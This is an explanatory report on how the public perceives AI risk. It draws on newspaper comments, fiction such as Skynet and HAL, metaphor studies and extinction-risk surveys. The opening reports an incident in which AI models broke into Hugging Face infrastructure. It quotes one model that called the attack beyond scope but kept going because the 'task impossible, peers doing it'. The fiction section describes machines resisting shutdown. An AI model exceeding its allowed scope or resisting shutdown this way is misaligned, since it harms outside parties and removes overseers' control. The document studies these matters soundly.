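Nobody configured the models to attack Hugging Face, though, so "humans configured this" isn't quite right. Against Moloch reprints a line that a model generated during one of that summer's incidents. The line described attacking outside infrastructure as beyond the intended scope, then gave a reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it". A program can produce that sentence without wanting anything. It is still awkward for Khlaaf's side, because the model had generated a correct description of the limit before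 crossing it, so clearer instructions might not have stopped it.

### Alarm as a sales pitch

In eight comments, with 152 upvotes, readers suspected AI companies of advertising the dangers of AI to make their technology look powerful, perhaps before selling shares or asking for a bailout. They said that nobody should trust the companies' own claims.

That August, in a passage oook.info quotes, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that AI bosses keep talking about destruction because "destructive potential is nonetheless potential", and investors will stop supplying money once they stop believing in that potential. Doctorow regards AI as an ordinary technology that some people will find useful. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, a commentary in Fortune, also warns that everyone promoting the story of human extinction has something to sell, but expects AI to bring "the most magical age in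 human history". Suspicion of extinction talk therefore appeals to people who think AI is wonderful as well as to people who think it is overrated.

This view also predates the incident. In 2023, a member of the discussion site MetaFilter wrote in the thread *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?* that the main danger was managers believing the hype and replacing workers with machines. The comment has 62 favourites. Three years later, Doctorow gave nearly the same warning, about a salesman who persuades your boss to replace you with a chatbot that can't do your job. The Star reported that many people had long dismissed the idea of killer robots as hysteria or calculated hype, and that more experts were giving serious warnings after the break-ins.

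The break-in at Hugging Face is a poor example of marketing. Hugging Face announced it first and contacted the FBI, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from OpenAI. A company hoping to impress investors would also have less damaging options than admitting that it had lost control of its own test. Still, Hugging Face is part of the industry too. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* describes an alliance that grew out of Hugging Face's frustration that it couldn't use the best American models to defend itself. According to the column, the alliance is mostly a lobbying effort to present open-source AI as a safety tool while regulators consider restricting it.

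Two commenters defended Soares by pointing out that safety researchers gave these warnings long before there was money in it. This is a fair defense, since the institute he runs dates from 2000 and sells no AI. It doesn't clear the executives, who may well have mixed motives. But motives don't settle whether the danger is real, since people can profit from warning about real dangers, as smoke alarm makers do.

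Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that warnings from AI leaders are the main reason for the public's poor opinion of AI. In a post that Against Moloch quotes, he blamed "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades. Amodei has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the comments fit it fairly well. Six themes (greed, government failure, oligarchs, criminal penalties, unsupervised laboratories and alarm as a product) express distrust of AI companies, their owners or the government, and together have 42 per cent of the upvotes. Distrust of the companies led some readers to believe the warnings and others to dismiss them.

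When the analysis came out, one person replied that these two sceptical arguments had seemed the most common everywhere, including on YouTube, Reddit and Hacker News and at work. They account for only 12 per cent of the comments on Soares's essay and 8 per cent of the upvotes. Adding the comments that called the leap to extinction unjustified, the threat overblown or the industry a financial bubble brings the total to 35 comments and 456 upvotes, the same number of upvotes as the theme of slowing down received alone.

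The analysis may undercount sceptics. The four comments that called the threat overblown averaged about three upvotes, just above the cut-off of two, so others like them probably fell below it and were excluded. People who think the subject is silly may also not have read an essay by Soares.

### One model and one readership

Claude Fable coded all 199 comments, and the analyst reported no manual check like the one the LessWrong researchers did. One person could recode them all in an afternoon.

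The choice of model also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic makes Claude Fable and had just admitted to break-ins by its own models, and some of the readers were accusing AI companies of greed, crimes and untrustworthy accounts. Nothing in the table suggests bias in Anthropic's favor, since hostile themes fill much of the top half. Using a second model from another company would still be a sensible precaution.

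The readers aren't typical of the public either. They lean left, which probably helps explain why comments about oligarchs and end-stage capitalism were popular. The same reader can also upvote dozens of comments, so the 4,372 upvotes could have come from a few thousand readers or a few hundred.

Evidence from earlier years is very thin. Ludditus' blog post *not everyone is dumb* (2025) reproduces comments that New York Times readers wrote about AI in March 2025. One reader granted that AI might help to design medicines, but asked what most of the electricity and investment was achieving, and suggested that the answer was targeted advertising. In 2026, four comments on Soares's essay made similar complaints about electricity, water and money, and received 53 upvotes in total. But the blogger chose the 2025 comments because they seemed worth praising, as the title suggests, so they can't show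 what most readers thought that year.

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of newspaper comments on AI risk from before 2022, although readers already had plenty to comment on. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk gave similar warnings over the next few years. The comments on Soares's essay therefore show what these readers argued in 2026, but not how much their arguments had changed.

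A researcher could apply the same themes to comments under articles about Hawking's warning, many of which should still be online. But the composition effect would be a serious problem. The New York Times had about a million digital subscribers at the end of 2014 and has more than ten million now, so most commenters in 2026 may not have been reading the paper when Hawking spoke.

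## What people compare AI to: Terminator, Asimov, Cylons and everyday metaphors

Comments on Soares's essay that framed AI through fiction received few of the upvotes, but readers who compared AI companies to Los Alamos were also using a reference point. A reference point is a story, character or comparison that people use to explain what AI is or might do, and it usually implies a way AI could go wrong. Someone who compares AI to Skynet expects a different disaster from someone who compares it to a genie or a badly raised child, and would take different precautions.

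### Why the machines in the stories become dangerous

In the first *Terminator* film (1984), a soldier from the future explains that Skynet, the military AI, "saw all people as a threat" and decided within a microsecond to exterminate them. *Terminator 2* (1991) explains this more fully, and *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) reprints that explanation as a case study for students. The armed forces hand their strategic decisions to Skynet, which learns faster and faster and becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet launches missiles at Russia because it knows the counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

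Neither explanation mentions hatred. Skynet launches a nuclear attack because people are able to stop it, which is an example of instrumental convergence. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) summarizes the theme of the series as an AI that becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. Most people probably remember it that way too, but this summary omits Skynet's reason for attacking in the second film, which is that people try to shut it down.

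HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), also kills people who plan to switch it off. By then it has already made an error it should have been incapable of making. The film only hints at why. After an astronaut disconnects HAL, a recorded briefing reveals that HAL alone had known the mission's real purpose during the voyage. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name and the sequel, *2010*, explain that HAL's designers built it to report information accurately, but officials then ordered it to keep the purpose secret from the two astronauts, and it couldn't do both. This explanation gives good reason to blame the officials, but someone who remembers only HAL's calm voice and red eye may conclude that clever computers go mad.

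Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws. A robot must not harm people or, by doing nothing, let them come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Many of the stories are about conflicts between these laws or gaps in them. In "Runaround" (1942), a man on Mercury casually orders an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The makers have strengthened this robot's instinct to protect itself, so at a certain distance from the pool the danger balances the order, and the robot runs in circles. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), engineers have changed some robots' first law so that it no longer forbids letting people come to harm by doing nothing. A robot psychologist points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above somebody, knowing it could catch the weight in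 time, and then let it fall.

The American journalist Matthew Yglesias quotes a more general objection to Asimov's laws in the Slow Boring essay *The case for Terminator analogies* (spring 2022). A robot that strictly followed the rule against letting people come to harm would have to intervene constantly to prevent the slightest risk. If it followed the rule loosely, its behaviour would depend on human judgement about when the rule applies, which nobody knows how to write down. Some films have taken the strict reading to its conclusion. In *I, Robot* (2004), which borrows Asimov's laws, an AI sets out to confine people for their own protection, and in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) one imprisons humanity to end conflict.

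These stories are about literal obedience, so they make the problem look solvable through more careful wording. Developers of language models also have to train a model to follow the rules they write, and it may learn something slightly different.

The Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica* are closer to the popular idea of a robot uprising. In the 2003 series, people build the Cylons as workers and soldiers, and the Cylons rebel. (In the 1978 original, an alien race built them.) After a forty-year truce, they return with models that look human, including some that believe they are human. One seduces a scientist and plants a backdoor in the fleet's navigation software, which lets the Cylons shut down nearly every warship. The *Galactica* survives because its commander refused to network its computers.

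The Cylon story combines two independent dangers, that machine servants will rebel and that machines will pass as human. The rebellion requires machines that can resent how people treat them, and it suggests treating machines better or not building them. Machines don't need feelings to pass as human, and fraudsters already use chatbots and cloned voices to impersonate people. The commander's precaution of keeping important systems off the network is still sensible.

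In 2003, Nick Bostrom described a paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose overriding goal is to make paperclips, and which therefore turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Members of Physics Forums discussed a similar example, the stamp collector. The paperclip maximiser feels no resentment or fear, but it would destroy people who had never threatened it because it could use the materials they live on. This difference from Skynet matters for safety, since Skynet might have had no reason to attack in *Terminator 2* if nobody had tried to shut it down.

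### Who named films before ChatGPT

Most Americans knew at least one of these stories before they used a chatbot. In a 2016 CBS News survey that *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites, only 19 per cent had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. How often people brought up these films themselves depended heavily on how researchers asked.

The answers that drew most on films come from *Us vs. Them* (2017), which interviewed 22 people about the March 2016 Go match between the champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program. Asked what the term "AI" brought to mind, most participants described watching science fiction films, according to a passage reproduced in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018). They named Skynet, HAL, the machines of *The Matrix*, the Marvel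 villain Ultron and the robot boy in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. Participants also tended to talk about AlphaGo as "an 'other'", a rival comparable to a human, and feared that it might become a threat to humanity. But the interviews were about a contest between a man and a machine, and 22 people is a very small sample.

In a larger British survey, reported in *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered in their own words, only 14 (about 2 per cent) mentioned fiction. Two named *The Terminator* and six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, though some of those six may have thought of it because the question contained its title. Many more, 156 people (25 per cent), mentioned robots. When the survey later listed eight common ideas about AI, 44 per cent of the sample recognised the one in which computers become more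 powerful than people, so that idea was much better known than the few mentions of films suggest.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, researchers asked specialists from several disciplines which stories about AI dominated. Many thought the public would picture a robot uprising from science fiction, and some expected *Terminator* in particular. The British answers support the expectation about robots but not the one about an uprising.

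An American survey had similar results. In spring 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 people to describe AI in one word (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). About 37 per cent thought of robots or androids. Another 11 per cent thought of some future technology, and often named a fictional machine such as HAL or R2-D2, the helpful robot in *Star Wars*.

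In the same survey, people didn't always find the stories they knew realistic. Only 35 per cent thought the *Terminator* films portray AI realistically, while 49 per cent thought they don't. For *2001*, 44 per cent found the portrayal realistic, and for *I, Robot*, 51 per cent did. The highest figures were for two newer works, *Black Mirror* (57 per cent), a television series about technology that harms people in more or less familiar societies, and *Her* (54 per cent), a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. So before ChatGPT, many Americans already found stories about manipulation and attachment more believable than stories about extermination.

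### Names in use since ChatGPT

Nobody appears to have counted how often people on forums or social media named these works before and after November 2022, so it is unclear whether *Terminator* comparisons have become more or less common there.

Film titles are hard to search for, which may be part of the reason. When Jordan and colleagues looked for science fiction in papers from a leading computing conference, they searched for the term itself because titles such as "Terminator" and "Avatar" can produce hundreds of false matches. A search of Reddit for "Her" would also match ordinary uses of the pronoun. Raw totals would also rise because people now talk about AI more, so a researcher would need to measure the share of AI comments that mention each work and allow for the release of new films.

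The film *Her* is one of the newer comparisons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" in May 2024, when the company announced GPT-4o, a model people could talk to aloud. In the film, the AIs form intimate relationships with many people at once and then leave. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* counts this among the least apocalyptic failures in fiction, since the AIs mostly change people for the better. As a warning, *Her* is about gradual harm through attachment, which r/ChatGPT users began to post about more often after 2023.

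*Don't Look Up* (2021) is an unusual reference point because it has no dangerous machine. Two astronomers warn that a comet is heading for Earth, and politicians, journalists and a technology billionaire ignore the warning, mock it or try to profit from the comet. Max Tegmark used the title in *TIME* in April 2023 to complain about how people were responding to warnings about AI. The comparison explains why people might fail to stop a disaster but assumes that the disaster is coming, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that AI is dangerous.

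After ChatGPT came out, members of Tildes, a small discussion site, discussed an article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the thread *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*. One was baffled that so many people took the paperclip scenario seriously, and knew it from *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 game in which the player is the AI. This member thought a 2018 short story, "Sort by Controversial", described the real risk of language models. In the story, programmers train a model on Reddit to write statements that set people against one another. Another member agreed that the story exposed something real, having had a couple of arguments in which they couldn't believe that anyone could disagree in good faith. This is only one conversation, but in it someone replaced a story about a machine's goals with one about how machine-written text affects people.

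### The dispute over *Terminator*

In March 2021, Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper on a podcast whether the threat in *Terminator 2* was "for real". Piper, who takes the danger of AI seriously, answered that the danger doesn't look much like *Terminator*, and that stories about robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on AI risk by making it seem ridiculous. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, skluug, disagreed in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. The essay argues that, apart from the time travel, Skynet is exactly what people who worry about AI risk have in mind. They fear that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals.

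Specialists usually complained that the *Terminator* films suggest malice. Yudkowsky had said in 2018 that everyone in the debate was tired of journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article, and that nobody sensible expected computers to develop a spontaneous desire to hurt people. skluug replies that Skynet has no such desire either, and suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a program calls humanity a plague. The reply is good because the first two *Terminator* films both explain Skynet's attack as self-defence.

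In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) called Skynet malevolent and argued that the real risk comes from indifference. "Malevolent" is unfair to the plot, since Skynet goes after people because they are a threat. But the distinction is still useful, because Skynet isn't indifferent either, and the film doesn't show how a machine could kill everyone as a side effect. Eden thought *2001* and *Ex Machina* (2014) had subtler and more rational AIs.

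The essay doesn't answer the complaint about consciousness, and the films do mislead on this point. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware just before the panic and the attack, so a viewer could easily conclude that a machine is safe until it becomes conscious. The plot works just as well without that moment. In Yglesias's retelling, Skynet's rapid learning frightens its minders, they decide to kill it, and it fights back because it can't achieve its goals if it is dead. Yet even Yglesias writes that the question is whether a machine could plausibly learn at that rate and become self-aware.

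Yglesias says the relevant part of the Terminator films happens offscreen, when Skynet starts a nuclear war, and has nothing to do with Arnold Schwarzenegger. But fights with androids take up most of the running time. People who replied to skluug pointed out that the films therefore put the danger in robot bodies and show people winning, whereas with a real superintelligence there might never be a battle to fight. Cave and colleagues were concerned instead that people who imagine AI with a body might worry about killer robots with guns and overlook biased algorithms.

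Yglesias also defends the films for their politics, which most of their critics ignore. In *Terminator 2*, the heroes destroy the research that would lead to Skynet, but in the third film they turn out to have only delayed it. Yglesias thinks this is realistic, because armed forces that fear their rivals won't stop developing AI, and if America banned it, China would carry on the work. For the same reason, no army would accept Asimov's ban on harming people. This is the reckless makers account, and New York Times readers made much the same argument in 2026 when they called a global stop impossible. That account makes the films more useful than a thought experiment about paperclips, which leaves out who built the machine and why they were in a hurry.

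People who avoid comparing AI risk to *Terminator* mostly do so because they don't want to sound crazy, skluug suspects. In the essay, skluug argues that this backfires, because listeners who hear someone deny the resemblance and then describe machines wiping out humanity will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. This is persuasive for long conversations, but in a short one, a listener who hears the comparison may just treat the whole subject as entertainment. A member of a patient focus group quoted in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, who had probably first come across AI in Schwarzenegger's films, said that it represented "a fantasy world".

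According to a Tildes member's summary of the article, Lee uses the resemblance between AI risk and films as an argument against the risk itself. Films skip the months of work that an invention requires, which makes sudden superintelligence seem natural. They also have one villain, but millions of people use separate copies of chatbots, and if one copy turned bad, others could help fight it. Lee also argues that AIs in films are like people, with desires of their own, while companies have no reason to build AI that sets its own goals because closely controlled AI is more useful.

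The point about sudden inventions is reasonable, but it concerns how quickly danger would arrive, not whether it would. The argument that other copies would provide a defence is weaker, because copies of the same model share the same faults and may fail together. The leash argument has held up worst. A member of the thread had already objected that companies kept promising more autonomous AI, and companies have since built it. The models that broke into Hugging Face needed only a narrow goal to do it. A scenario can also resemble a film and still happen, so it is more useful to ask which parts of a forecast are there only for the sake of the story.

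Another criticism is that fear of Skynet draws attention away from present harms. *Apocalypse Delayed*, a chapter on *Terminator 2*, gives the example of AI that helps with criminal sentencing and might recommend harsher punishment for some racial groups. But people can worry about both, as many New York Times readers who wanted AI companies punished for the break-ins presumably did.

Evidence about how such films affect people's opinions is thin and doesn't clearly favour either side. In December 2017, researchers surveyed people from various backgrounds before and after they watched films including *The Terminator*, *Her* and *Ex Machina*. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI trust and AI fears*, the films polarised viewers' attitudes whether they portrayed AI positively or negatively. If merely mentioning *Terminator* has the same effect, it would alarm some listeners and put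 off others. But the survey asked mostly about the internet and which everyday tasks people would let an AI do, so its results may not apply to fear of extinction.

Surveys have found no sign that science fiction turns its audience against AI. In March 2020, 67 per cent of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted more development of AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who didn't watch it, according to UDaily's *Artificial intelligence*. People who like technology probably choose to watch more science fiction, so watching it may not have caused the difference. Nader and colleagues found that people who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. That belief was slightly more common among people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically (24 per cent) than among those who thought the portrayal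 unrealistic (19 per cent). The study reports a statistically significant relationship, but the gap between these two groups could easily be chance. Most of the effect seems to come from people with no opinion on realism, who were the least likely to think a takeover possible.

skluug hoped films could do for AI what they had done for asteroids, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) coincided with growing political support for planetary defence. In that account, however, people had first seen a real comet hit Jupiter. *The Terminator* had been famous for nearly forty years when the essay appeared, and the essay itself complains that hardly anyone was trying to prevent the disaster the film depicts. A well-known story evidently isn't enough without a real event that resembles it.

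### Twelve thousand metaphors

Most people asked to explain AI choose something more ordinary than a film. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a site for paid research studies, and asked them for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like … because …". The researchers told participants that accuracy didn't matter and disabled copying and pasting to discourage chatbot-written answers. After removing unusable answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, they had 11,790 metaphors.

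The study collected these metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024, from about a thousand new people a month. Technical problems left no data for July 2023 or for May to July 2024, so it covers 12 months. Even the first answers came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and after the pause letter. The study can therefore show how metaphors changed as people got used to chatbots, but not how people described AI before ChatGPT.

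To find the common metaphors, the team deleted frequent words such as "AI" and ran the topic model BERTopic on the answers. The model sorted about 80 per cent of the answers into 50 groups. The researchers discussed the groups and merged similar ones, such as "stringing together ideas" and "a chef combining ingredients", until they agreed on 20. They then added a leftover answer to the nearest group if its cosine similarity to the group's average was above 0.6. About 90 per cent of the answers ended up in a group. The table shows 14 of the 20 groups.

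| AI is like a … | Share of answers | Change over the period | From a participant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear trend | "a very smart scientific calculator" |
| Brain | 10% | No clear trend | "an external brain you can access" |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell | "if google pretended to be a human" |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose | "a good to average personal assistant" |
| Robot | 8% | Rose | "robot that tries to think" |
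| Computer | 7% | Fell | "a computer actively thinking" |
| Genie | 4% | No clear trend | "it can create positive and negative things" |
| Mirror | 4% | Fell | "a distorted mirror" |
| Child | 4% | Rose | "learns from those around it" |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose | "it always has the answer" |
| Friend | 2% | Rose | "a friend you never had" |
| Animal | 2% | No clear trend | "a tame wolf" |
| God | 1% | Rose | "It knows everything" |
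| Thief | 0.5% | No clear trend | "It's basically plagiarism" |

Science fiction appears mainly in the robot group, where one participant described a robot that resembles humans, "like the Terminator". The group grew over the period, so using chatbots doesn't seem to have stopped people from associating AI with robots. But the study doesn't report how many answers named a film. The 8 per cent can't be compared with the 25 and 37 per cent who mentioned robots in the earlier British and American surveys, because those surveys asked people to describe AI. Someone who thinks AI *is* a robot may well choose something else when asked what it is *like*.

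### Warmer and more human

Cheng and colleagues also scored how human each metaphor made AI sound. They used a language model that predicts missing words. In the sentence "AI is a teacher", the program hides "AI" and the model estimates how likely "he" or "she" would be in its place, compared with "it":

human likeness = log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

The researchers counted a metaphor as human-like, as with "teacher" but not "library", if it scored above 0, which means that a human pronoun is more likely. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period. This is a relative rise, equivalent to going from 20 to about 27 per cent of answers, for example. The share's correlation with time was 0.80, where 1 would mean a perfectly steady increase.

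To measure warmth, the researchers used lists of words that earlier research had linked with being warm or cold. They subtracted the average embedding of the cold words from that of the warm words to get an axis running from cold to warm. Each metaphor's warmth is the cosine similarity between its embedding and this axis, from −1 to 1. Average warmth rose by 41 per cent, with a less steady correlation of 0.62. Competence, measured in the same way, fell by 8 per cent.

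The 41 per cent rise may be smaller than it sounds. If the average score is close to zero, a tiny change can be a large percentage. On a scale two units long, for example, a rise from 0.050 to 0.0705 is 41 per cent. The program also misjudged some individual answers, rating "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Such errors matter less in an average of a thousand answers, as long as people don't start making particular kinds of jokes more often.

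The three changes partly come from a single shift, in which people chose computers and search engines less often and friends, teachers and assistants more often. Friends and teachers score higher than computers on both human likeness and warmth, while computers and search engines are among the highest-scoring metaphors for competence. The fall in competence scores therefore doesn't show that people thought AI was getting worse. The rise in human likeness also doesn't show that more people believed AI has a mind, since someone may compare it to a teacher only because it explains things.

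Different people answered each month, so the study can't show that anyone changed their own metaphor, as the researchers acknowledge. The gap in 2024 is also a limitation, because August is the only month of data after OpenAI announced GPT-4o that May.

People's metaphors for AI are linked to how much they trust it. Demographics, how often people used AI and when they answered explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding their metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21 per cent. People who called AI a thief had especially low trust in it, while those who called it a god or a brain had higher trust. Women and non-binary people chose "robot" and "genie" more often than men, who more often chose "search engine", "computer" and "teacher". The comparisons on a forum where men write most of the comments may therefore not reflect those the public uses.

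Friendly comparisons can still contain a warning. One participant compared AI to a dog that is gentle and loving but may suddenly bite, and another to an uncle who is right half the time because he has a lot to say but doesn't understand the context. Someone else imagined giving a caveman an object that makes fires and wheels, so that he never learns to make them himself, a harm that happens gradually and without a villain. The child who learns from those around it could pick up bad habits as well as good ones, which is the idea behind learned misbehaviour. Participants who chose a genie mostly seem to have had its magic in mind, rather than the folklore in which a genie often ruins people by granting exactly what they wished for.

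## What people name as a danger without being prompted

The people who compared AI to a genie or a search engine had been asked about AI, so they all had to discuss it. A survey question about danger in general that doesn't mention AI shows whether people think of AI at all.

### A list or a blank space

People are more likely to pick AI as a danger when pollsters list it than to name it unprompted. In a 2023 YouGov poll, about 17 per cent of British respondents picked AI or robots from a list of possible causes of human extinction. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) gave people three blank spaces instead, and estimated that 9 per cent of the British public would write AI in one of them.

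About nine in ten of Elsey and Moss's respondents wrote three threats in the blank spaces, while YouGov's respondents could choose up to three from a list but seem mostly to have chosen two. Other things being equal, each threat should therefore have appeared more often in the blank spaces. Climate change did (58 per cent, compared with 38 per cent on the list), but AI appeared less often. Nuclear war also appeared less often, but probably because many people just wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately.

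Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations for the low figure. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until somebody mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out because it sounds silly. If the second explanation is right, more people could start writing "AI" because the idea has become respectable, even if nobody is more worried.

A list can also create some of the worry it measures. In April 2023, YouGov found that 43 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Later in the same poll, 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending it. The second figure shouldn't be higher, since AI is only one possible cause.

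Open questions come closer to everyday reasoning because people in ordinary life aren't given a list of threats to choose from. In this respect they are better evidence than many forum discussions. For example, anyone who opened the Physics Forums thread *Fearing AI* had already seen AI named in the title as something to fear.

With only three spaces, though, someone who would have put AI fourth looks the same in the results as someone who has never considered it.

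### Three likely causes of human extinction

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, has repeatedly asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. The group counts anyone whose list includes AI as aware of the risk. It accepts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology".

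| When | People asked | Named AI | Rise since the previous wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Probably 350 | 6.9% | |
| April 2023 | 350 | 12.3% | 5 points, ± 4 |
| April 2024 | 300 | 15% | 3 points, ± 5 |
| December 2025 | 300 | 24% | 9 points, ± 6 |
| Summer or autumn 2026 | 300 | 34% | 10 points, ± 7 |

The latest post from the Existential Risk Observatory has no date, but it mentions "the rogue AI summer", so the group must have asked the question during or after the break-ins of 2026. The post gives a sample of 300 people. The group's report on April 2023 describes seven surveys of 50 people each, 350 in total.

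The size of the first sample is harder to establish. The original study, as the Existential Risk Observatory summarised it, had 500 participants in ten surveys of 50, and some of them were Dutch. The later report lists seven news items and videos from that round, so the American part was probably seven surveys, or 350 people. The percentage fits this, because 24 out of 350 rounds to 6.9 per cent, and no whole number out of 300 does.

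For a share p of n people, the usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 300 people, the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points for a share of 7 per cent and 5.4 points for a share of 34 per cent. Among the kind of people who take these surveys, the true share was therefore probably between 4 and 10 per cent at the start and between 29 and 39 per cent in 2026, a rise too large for chance to explain.

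The changes from one wave to the next are less certain, because both waves have a margin of error. The two most recent rises are clear, and the first is only just clear. There may have been no real change between April 2023 and April 2024.

The Observatory tentatively suggests that awareness rose faster in 2026 than in the previous two years, and perhaps as fast as it did after ChatGPT came out. The raw figures are consistent with this. The share grew by more than a point a month in early 2023, by about half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by roughly a point a month after that. But the latest rise could have been as small as 3 points, which would be no faster than before.

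### What the first wave can't show

The Existential Risk Observatory began asking within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the series contains no measurement from before the release. The Observatory reported that by April 2023, at least 80 per cent of the people in each of its surveys knew of ChatGPT. The same report gives the increase from 6.9 to 12.3 per cent as 178 per cent, but the correct figure is 78 per cent, because 12.3 is 178 per cent of 6.9.

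There is no baseline for November 2022, but even if nobody had named AI then, the first few weeks of ChatGPT could have added only about 7 points to the share who did. Most of the rise to 34 per cent came later, and more than half of it came after April 2024.

The low starting figure is also striking because so many Americans knew films about dangerous machines. A reader commenting on the post *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* told the Existential Risk Observatory they had assumed that most people knew *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or something similar, even if they dismissed such films as science fiction. That assumption was probably right, but knowing such stories evidently didn't lead many people to name machines among the three most likely causes of extinction.

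### Whether naming AI means being aware of it

The title of the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk) claims more than the survey question measures. One reader objected that people may know the argument about AI and still consider other causes of extinction more likely. The reader also pointed out that the same ranking can reflect very different estimates of the danger. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still list AI among three possible causes.

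The post's author accepted both points but doubted that either made much difference, because most people find human extinction almost absurd and few have three other serious candidates for it in mind. The British answers suggest otherwise. Nearly everyone there listed three things, and climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and asteroids all came up more often than AI. The respondents may not have worried much about any of these, but the other answers still competed with AI for the three spaces.

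Competition between threats for a place in people's answers could also affect the trend. If fewer people now think of a pandemic, for instance, more may name AI even if nobody's view of AI has changed. Figures for the other threats in each wave would show whether this happened. A change of vocabulary could have a similar effect, since someone who wrote "technology" in 2022 and "AI" in 2026, with the same fear in mind, would be counted as moving from unaware to aware.

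The respondents came from Prolific, where Cheng and colleagues also collected their metaphors. A commenter on the first study warned against generalising to the public from unweighted Prolific data, because the site's users are unusually liberal and educated, and 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. They are also paid to spend time online, so they may well have come across chatbots sooner than most Americans did. The 34 per cent figure is therefore doubtful as an estimate for the whole country. The trend is more reliable, provided the mix of people on Prolific stayed roughly the same.

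The Observatory also has a stake in the result, as it exists partly to raise this kind of awareness. But its counting rule leaves little room to code answers the way it might want. In both recent posts, it calls the measurement rough and admits that some participants didn't take all the questions seriously. In the latest, it says that the 34 per cent isn't very meaningful by itself.

### The same kind of question in Britain

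Elsey and Moss, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asked their question between 31 July and 2 August 2024. They also recruited through Prolific, but they had a much larger sample of 1,452 people and weighted the answers to match British adults on age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. People didn't learn the survey's topic until they had started it, which should have kept out some of those with a special interest in extinction.

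A language model sorted the answers into categories, and a person checked its work. Nine per cent of people named AI, 10 per cent natural disasters, 25 per cent cosmic events such as asteroid strikes, and 37 per cent pandemics. Seventy-five per cent gave at least one answer about war or weapons of mass destruction.

Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto hadn't raised concerns about it. Elsey and Moss had no ready explanation, but noted that these voters were much less likely to name climate change. Respondents could give only three answers, so leaving out climate change may have given many of these voters room to name AI.

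The British figure is lower than the 15 per cent that the Observatory found in the United States a few months earlier, but this may not reflect a real difference between the countries. *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, gives an Observatory figure of 19 per cent for the UK, about twice what Elsey and Moss found. Samples of this kind are unlikely to differ that much by chance alone, so the weighting, wording or coding probably contributed. Changes within one survey series are therefore better evidence than comparisons between two.

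### Why Americans say they worry

To learn why people worry about AI, researchers have to mention it in the question and leave the danger open.

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life to say in their own words what concerned them most. Their answers included job losses, privacy, the possibility of AI surpassing human skills, and people losing their connection with one another.

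In June 2025, 57 per cent of Americans surveyed by Pew Research Center rated AI's risks for society as high or very high, and Pew asked them for their main reason. The table shows the four reasons described in *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025). The last column shows each reason as a share of all Americans surveyed, calculated by multiplying its share within this group by 57 per cent.

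| Main reason | Of those who see high risks | Of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI weakens human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| AI makes accurate information harder to find or recognise | 18% | 10% |
| People may be unable to control AI | 17% | 10% |
| People use AI for crime and other bad purposes | 11% | 6% |

Job loss isn't one of these four reasons, though some people named it in 2021. But it was a leading worry among Americans concerned about AI in Pew's June 2026 survey, as TechSpot (2026) reported.

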